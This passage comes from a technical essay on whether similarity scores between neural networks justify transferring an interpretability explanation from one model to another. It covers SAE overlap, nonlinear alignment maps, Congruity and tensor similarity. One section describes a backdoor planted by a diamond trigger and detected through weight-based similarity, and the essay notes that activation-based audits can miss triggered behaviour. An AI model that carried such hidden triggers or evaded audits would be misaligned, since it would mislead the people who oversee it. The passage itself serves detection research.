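A low similarity score can come from the SAEs rather than the models, as Lan and colleagues' scores for Pythia-70m suggested. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

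Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for the same layer of Pythia-160m, each with 32,768 latents, shared only 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the unshared latents still had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest available partner in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words. Even across nine SAEs for the same layer of Pythia, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one.

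These figures depend on how the SAEs are trained. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activity overlapped more than SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier work found over 90% overlap in GPT-2 with smaller ReLU SAEs.

If "feature geometry" means the directions in an SAE, this is a counterexample to necessity, because a correct explanation of the model holds whichever SAE one uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model really uses. A defender of the assumption could therefore say it concerns the model's real features, but would then need a reliable way to find them.

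A follow-up study suggests that the differences between dictionaries are partly superficial. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared in the others, again requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were often active on fragments of words.

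The unstable latents also tended to span the same subspace in different SAEs, even though their individual directions differed. Many sets of four perpendicular directions span the same four-dimensional space. One set is the coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another is (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so comparing individual latents would find no shared directions, although comparing subspaces would show that both sets span exactly the same space.

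Some conclusions about a network may also hold when the SAE dictionary changes. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations and reports that its measure of causal localisation is stable across separately trained networks, even where the SAE directions are not stable across seeds.

For an auditor, it is more useful to know whether two matched latents have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper suggests comparing effects in the same way for steering.

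### Some map always exists

Someone who thinks geometric similarity is necessary for transfer can loosen the definition of similarity further. In the examples above, some map still relates the two models, such as cubing the state or encoding with one SAE and decoding with the other. Perhaps two geometries should count as similar whenever such a map exists, even if it is nonlinear. The language models that Oozeer and colleagues related with a nonlinear map would then count as similar.

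But such a map exists for almost any two models. Suppose no two inputs produce the same activation in model A. Then we can map each activation in A to model B's activation for the same input, even if B has random weights. If any such map counts as similarity, then similarity is necessary for transfer, but only because nearly every pair of models is similar. It is not sufficient, because an explanation of a trained model does not hold for a random one.

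The list covers only activations from ordinary inputs, so the defender might also require the map to give the right results when researchers intervene. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this requirement isn't enough either. Its maps connect a network with an algorithm rather than with another network, but they are directly relevant to whether two networks share an explanation.

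The test they examine comes from causal abstraction. Suppose an auditor thinks that B first works out the topic of a request and then its purpose. She runs B on one request about burglary and another about cooking. In the cooking run, she replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds the topic with the same part from the burglary run. If she is right, B's output should match that of the proposed algorithm with its topic set to burglary and everything else taken from the cooking request. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

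The topic may be spread across many neurons, so an invertible function called an alignment map can first convert the activation into new coordinates, some of which hold the topic. After the swap, the inverse converts the result back into an activation. Researchers usually restrict the alignment map to rotations and reflections, which are linear.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction the test is nearly empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

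- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, each possible output results from some activation.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm that solves the same task then has an alignment map with which every swap gives the predicted output. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can calculate from it whatever the algorithm would have calculated. Every output has at least one activation that leads to it, so the inverse map can return one that gives the required answer. The map thus performs the computation that the auditor attributes to the network. "Topic first" and "purpose first" would both fit B perfectly, whichever order B actually uses.

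The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps on several tasks. In the most informative experiment, they knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to use that one. The task was to decide whether "(p and q) or (q and r)" is true, where each letter stands for whether two given vectors are equal. One can calculate "p and q" and "q and r" first, or one can calculate q and "p or r" first, since "q and (p or r)" is logically the same. These are the accuracies at the second layer:

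| Values the network learned to compute | Values in the proposed algorithm | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | "p and q", "q and r" | about 100% | close to 100% |
| "p and q", "q and r" | q, "p or r" | about 75% | close to 100% |
| q, "p or r" | q, "p or r" | about 100% | about 100% |
| q, "p or r" | "p and q", "q and r" | about 65% | about 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm for both networks, but nonlinear maps fitted the wrong one about as well. An auditor who used nonlinear maps to check whether these two networks share an explanation would conclude that they do.

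The researchers also tested Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the two names recur in the same order and chooses the answer accordingly. With nonlinear maps, the swaps reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this result because it assumes that the network solves the task.

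The success on untrained models depended on familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues fitted and tested the maps on different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map worked reasonably well. Testing a map on new names can therefore expose some false matches, but it might not expose all of them, because in the task with p, q and r the nonlinear maps fitted the wrong algorithm even on newly generated vectors.

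### Which maps should count?

The results support using linear maps, or at least tightly limiting nonlinear ones. As the largest Pythia model learned to complete the sentences, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas a complex nonlinear map was nearly 100% accurate from the beginning. The argument about what the next layer can readily use also supports linear maps, because a linear map can't perform a long calculation that the network doesn't perform. Sutter and colleagues say that their results might incline one towards the view that models represent information linearly, but that they can't justify this view formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

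*Parasite Features* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about linear maps, showing that they can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps increase this risk, and in one of the paper's examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps where simple ones fail, because some features may not be linear.

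*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different restriction. Its maps are linear and cannot lengthen any vector, so they can't amplify a weak signal into a strong one. Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but require them to preserve the network's dynamics. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step. If a single invertible map matches the states of two such networks before and after every update, their fixed points correspond one to one. Cubing the state satisfies this condition, but no map can satisfy it between a network with eight fixed points and one with four. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps can differ from layer to layer, so they face no comparable constraint.

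Restricting the allowed maps makes similarity informative again, but similarity is then not necessary for transfer when the restriction excludes a correct match. If only linear maps are allowed, the networks that store h and h⁹ count as dissimilar, although the same explanation holds for both. A low score is therefore not enough reason for the auditor to discard her explanation of model A. She can still test it directly in B, for example by swapping the topic information between requests. If B's features are not linear, she may first need a more flexible method to find that information, and she should test that method on requests and topics that weren't used to fit it.

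## Under what conditions can similarity be proved to be enough?

An auditor would save the most work if a high similarity score let her skip testing her explanation in model B. The colour and digit classifiers show that no score is enough by itself to justify skipping the test. Guarantees exist under extra assumptions. In the simplest case, the two models' features differ only by an exact rotation, and applying that rotation to any probe preserves its readings. Real models are never related by an exact rotation, so the useful theorems are about scores that are high but imperfect.

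### What a high score implies for probes

Suppose a researcher fits a separate linear probe for refusal in each model. She gives each of n inputs a target value, such as 1 for a request that model A refuses and −1 for any other, and collects these values in a list z. In model A she then looks for weights w that make the readings Xw agree with z but are not too large:

maximise z·(Xw)/n − (b/2)‖w‖²

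The best w is proportional to Xᵀz, so A's readings are proportional to XXᵀz. Likewise, B's readings are proportional to YYᵀz. The inner product of the two lists of readings measures how well the probes agree on refusal.

Harvey and colleagues average this agreement over random targets, which assign each input an independent value with variance 1. The average is proportional to ‖YᵀX‖², the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the models' agreement with themselves gives exactly CKA. Penalising the size of the readings instead of the weights leads, by the same steps, to the average squared correlation from CCA. Penalising both gives ridge regression, a common way to train probes.

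A high CKA or CCA therefore means that separately fitted probes tend to agree on randomly chosen targets. The derivation also explains why CKA depends so heavily on directions in which the activations vary a lot. A probe with small weights can produce strong readings only from those directions.

The average doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular concept. In the earlier example with a CKA of 0.9999, A represents refusal on a low-variance coordinate that B doesn't share, so B's probe for it outputs zero on every input. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst agreement over all targets of a fixed length. The worst case doesn't help the auditor, because with more inputs than dimensions there is always some target that a model doesn't represent at all, and the agreement on it is zero. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing models on a fixed target when a researcher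 has a specific hypothesis. An auditor could do this for refusal, but she would need labelled requests, and she could also use those to test A's probe in B directly.

Their formulas do give a guarantee for individual concepts if we use a distance instead of a normalised average. Let K_X be XXᵀ divided by the sum of its diagonal entries, define K_Y in the same way, and let D = ‖K_X − K_Y‖. For every target z of length 1, the lists of readings K_X z and K_Y z differ by at most D. In the example, D is about 0.014. A's readings for a target along the shared coordinate have length 0.99, so B must represent that concept almost equally well. But A's readings for refusal have length 0.0099, which is less than D. The guarantee is only useful for concepts that A represents strongly compared with D.

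Harvey and colleagues connect this distance to the Procrustes distance P between the two models, computed after the same scaling:

D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

Here R is the effective number of dimensions over which K_X and K_Y differ, and is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance therefore means that D is also small. But the Procrustes distance can be large even when D is small, if the difference is spread over many dimensions, so Procrustes is the stricter measure. Even so, P is only 0.14 in the example, and its maximum is 1.41.

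These results apply to the inputs in the tables and to probes fitted separately in each model. They don't cover steering, explanations of an algorithm, or new inputs on which two cues are no longer correlated.

### One network with thousands of explanations

Another difficulty in proving that an interpretation transfers is that a single network can have many interpretations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations made of logic gates.

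They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. Each had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. One neuron can have several readings. For example, suppose its activity is p + q, where the inputs p and q are each 0 or 1. A researcher who counts the neuron as on when its activity is at least 1 will find that it computes "p or q", but if she counts it as on only when its activity is 2, she will find that it computes "p and q".

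They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might run. In 159 cases, including some for each algorithm, every swap of activations had the predicted effect.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Keeping only the explanations with the fewest components still left more than one.

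Enumeration is impossible in a language model, so it isn't clear how far this problem extends. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. It matters for the claim of sufficiency, though, because model A may not have a single interpretation that could transfer. If B is an exact copy of A, every explanation of A fits B equally well, including any that are misleading about both.

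### Comparing sets of networks

Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* addresses this problem by comparing sets of networks instead of individual explanations. An implementation of an interpretation is any network with a given architecture that the interpretation correctly describes. The network's parts can be matched to the algorithm's variables only in ways allowed by a fixed class. For example, the implementations of "check the topic, then the purpose" are all the weight settings that make B's architecture do this. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

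To allow for degrees of difference between interpretations, Sun and Toneva define a distance, d_interp. It is the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other. They also define an interpretation's width κ, which they call interpretive compression, as the greatest distance between any two of its implementations.

The permitted correspondences have to be limited. Suppose two networks give the same outputs on a task but use different algorithms. A third network could run both algorithms side by side and average their outputs. Both algorithms would then describe this third network, each covering half of it. Sun and Toneva prove that interpretive equivalence reduces to having the same outputs if any level of detail is allowed.

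They measure the similarity of two models' activations by how well a linear map can convert one into the other. Let H₁ and H₂ be the activations of all hidden layers, joined into one long list for each model. The distance is

d_repr = max( min over M of ‖MH₁ − H₂‖, min over N of ‖H₁ − NH₂‖ )

where neither M nor N may lengthen any vector. If M converts H₁ exactly into H₂ and N converts it back, neither map can shorten the activations, because the other could not restore their length. With ordinary lengths, the distance is therefore 0 only if a rotation or reflection relates the two models. This is close to the rotation-invariant similarity that Krampis and colleagues have in mind, although it compares activations and theirs compares features.

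A method called Congruity uses this distance to estimate whether two models share an interpretation, without finding out what it is:

1. Make two variants of model A by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Do the same for model B.
2. Compare the distance between A's two variants with the distance between one of them and a variant of B. Score 1 if A's variants are at least as close to each other, and 0 otherwise.
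3. Make the same comparison starting from B, and add the two scores.
4. Repeat this many times and let s be the average sum, which lies between 0 and 2. The congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is 1 and the congruity is 1. If a model's variants are always closer to each other than to the other model's, s is 2 and the congruity is 0. If this is true in 70% of comparisons, s is 1.4 and the congruity is 0.6.

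High congruity doesn't prove that the sets are the same. Suppose A's variants lie close together, while B's are spread around them in many directions, each at a distance of 1. Two variants of B are then typically about 1.41 apart, so each is closer to A's variants than to the other. The comparisons starting from A score 1 and those starting from B score 0. Their sum is 1, so congruity is perfect even though the two sets are quite different.

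### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva prove three main results about two models that perform the same task. The most important assumptions are these:

- The two models' outputs differ by less than Δ.
- In model i, a linear map recovers the output from every layer with an error below δᵢ, and another recovers every layer from the output with an error below δᵢ. Neither map may lengthen vectors.
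- A small change to a network causes at most a proportional change in its recorded activations. The constant of proportionality is Lip.
- The distance between implementations depends only on quantities that one can recover from the recorded activations with an error below ω.

They also assume that at least one implementation of the second interpretation, built in the first model's architecture, satisfies the second condition. That condition is hard to satisfy because early layers of a language model contain many details of the text that barely affect the prediction, and the output may not be enough to recover them.

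The first result gives an upper limit on how far apart the two interpretations can be:

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

This part of the theorem concerns sufficiency, since a small d_repr helps to keep the limit low. But the limit also includes the widths κ₁ and κ₂, which remain even if the activations match perfectly. If both are 1 and every other term is 0, the theorem allows a distance of up to 2 between two sets that are each 1 wide. Perfect similarity therefore proves that two interpretations are nearly equivalent only if each has a very narrow range of implementations. Sun and Toneva note that the activations become less informative as this range grows. This is awkward for an auditor, who would like an explanation that covers many different networks.

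The second result is meant to show that similarity is necessary:

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (Lip + 1)

The inequality appears to have no content. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows, from the same assumptions, that d_repr is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, which is the total error in going from A's layers to A's output, then to B's nearly identical output, and then to B's layers. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, and since distances can't be negative, any distance satisfies the inequality.

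The lemma also weakens the first result. If the output nearly determines every layer, two models with similar outputs must have similar activations, whatever algorithms they use. Suppose δ₁ and δ₂ are 0.1 and Δ is 0.05. Then d_repr is at most 0.25, and the last four terms of the upper limit add up to between 0.25 and 0.5, so measuring the similarity can change this part of the limit by at most a factor of two.

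The third result concerns Congruity. Let p be the probability that two variants of A are closer to each other than to a variant of B. For a margin ε,

p ≥ 1 − P(two variants of A are more than κ₁ + ε apart) − P(A's and B's variants are less than d_interp − ε apart)

where both distances are between activations. So if each interpretation's implementations form a compact cluster and the clusters are well separated, Congruity should be low. As printed, the theorem places no upper limit on ε, but the argument needs κ₁ + ε to be no larger than d_interp − ε. Otherwise it could give the wrong answer for two identical interpretations. Their d_interp is 0, so the second probability is 0. If A's variants are never more than κ₁ apart, the first is 0 as well and p would have to be 1, although by symmetry it is ½.

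The theorems therefore don't prove that similarity is both necessary and sufficient for sharing an interpretation, although the paper describes its conditions that way. The evidence for Congruity comes mainly from experiments.

### How well Congruity works

The first experiment used networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. After sorting, one algorithm checks that odd and even numbers alternate, and another compares the differences between neighbours. One of the counting algorithms replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

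They turned each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. The training made each variant respond to interventions as the original did. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The 0.43 may include comparisons of each algorithm with itself, so the average between different sorting algorithms may be lower. Either way, the activations reflected how closely the algorithms were related, even though the networks all gave nearly the same answers. This is good evidence for the graded claim, at least when comparing whole sets of networks. However, training the variants to share intermediate steps may have made their activations more alike than those of independently trained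 networks.

The second experiment used real language models, which had to finish sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if John and Mary are out shopping and John hands over a drink, the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads produce when the two names are swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences.

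Average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The largest model had 2.9 billion parameters, so the method can work across a wide range of sizes. But every pair with the same circuit also came from the same family, and models in a family share a tokenizer and training data, so the result would look much the same if Congruity detected families instead of algorithms. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160m with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410m with GPT-2 small, were also unusually congruent, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

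In a third experiment, they compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they expected to depend mostly on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions. The overall score is about the same as the average within the sorting group, and it is hard to say what such a middling score means for two tasks in one model.

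None of these experiments proves the strict claim. Each Congruity score compares sets of variants on particular tasks, and two models that use the same algorithm to find "Mary" may still use different ones to refuse requests. To apply the method, a researcher also has to know which components don't matter for the task. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a complete circuit, since she can test the effect of each component separately. But she has to run these tests in model B as well as in A, so she can't skip the interventions in B.

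The choice of alterations also affects the score. If the variants barely differ from the original models, each stays closest to its own model and the score is near 0, even if A and B use the same algorithm. Drastic alterations can make the variants of one model as far apart as the two models are, which raises the score. Sun and Toneva say that the alterations determine the level of detail at which Congruity compares two interpretations. The auditor would need to choose that level before she could interpret the result, and she couldn't learn what the shared interpretation is, even from a perfect score.

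### Comparing weights instead of activations

Activations can only be compared on inputs that were tested. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by comparing weights. The method applies to networks that use multiplication in place of activation functions such as ReLU. A typical layer computes two linear functions of its input, multiplies them entry by entry and applies another linear map. The network's output is therefore a polynomial in its input, and two polynomials are the same function exactly when their coefficients match.

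Comparing the raw weights would not work, because different weights can give the same polynomial. For example, one network might store the function 2x₁x₂ as a single entry of 2 for the pair (x₁, x₂). Another might store it as an entry of 1 for (x₁, x₂) and an entry of 1 for (x₂, x₁). The cosine between these two tables is

(2·1 + 0·1) / (2·√2) ≈ 0.71

Tensor similarity first averages over all orders of the variables, which makes the tables identical and the cosine 1. In Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' version, the score equals the average agreement between the two networks' outputs over normally distributed random inputs, but they calculate it exactly from the weights. They prove that the score is 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input.

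Tensor similarity can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in activations on ordinary inputs. Suppose one network computes x₁ and another computes x₁ + x₂x₃, where x₃ is 0 unless the input contains a secret trigger. On inputs without the trigger, the outputs are identical, and so are any hidden activations that only the trigger would change. Over random inputs, the average square is 1 for the first output and 2 for the second, and the average of their product is 1. The tensor similarity is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71.

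Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The diamond made the network answer 9 in 96% of cases, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. To measure how clearly each method detects the change, they took the average similarity between versions of the network from the same phase of training and subtracted the average similarity between versions from before and after the backdoor.

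| What they compared | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights (cosine) | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but this requires knowing that the diamond is the trigger. Among the methods that don't need this knowledge, tensor similarity did best, and it also showed which digit the attack affected. In another test, a network learned to recognise ten digits and was then trained on only nine, so that it forgot the 9. Tensor similarity for the 9 clearly separated the training stages with and without that digit, whereas CKA on the outputs gave a much weaker signal.

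They also compared 101 training stages of a small language model that has two attention layers. The similarity of its last activations on ordinary text separated only the earliest stages from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct phases. There was no known change to detect, so this result is harder to judge.

The proof applies only to a score of exactly 1. If the second network computes x₁ + 0.01x₂x₃ instead, the tensor similarity is 0.99995, but a large enough x₂x₃ can change the answer. Average scores for probes have the same weakness. The method also excludes nearly all current language models because their layers are not polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that the networks it does cover can compete with standard ones, and would be useful as test beds even if they could not.

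Tensor similarity is also a measure of functional similarity, so even a perfect score doesn't show that two networks use the same algorithm. For example, two networks that check topic and purpose in opposite orders would score 1 if their outputs always agreed. Among the earlier linear networks, A and B both return their input, so their tensor similarity is 1 although their CKA is 0.71. C and D output different coordinates, so their tensor similarity is 0 although their hidden activations are identical.

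A stronger guarantee might come from comparing parts of networks, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose as a next step. As explained earlier, an account of an algorithm transfers only if converting an activation before the computation gives the same result as converting it afterward. In polynomial networks with linear transfer maps, each of these results is a polynomial function of the activation. If the two polynomials have a tensor similarity of 1 and the same overall size, the results match for every activation, including edited ones. A researcher would still have to find the maps and check the condition at each step in the account.
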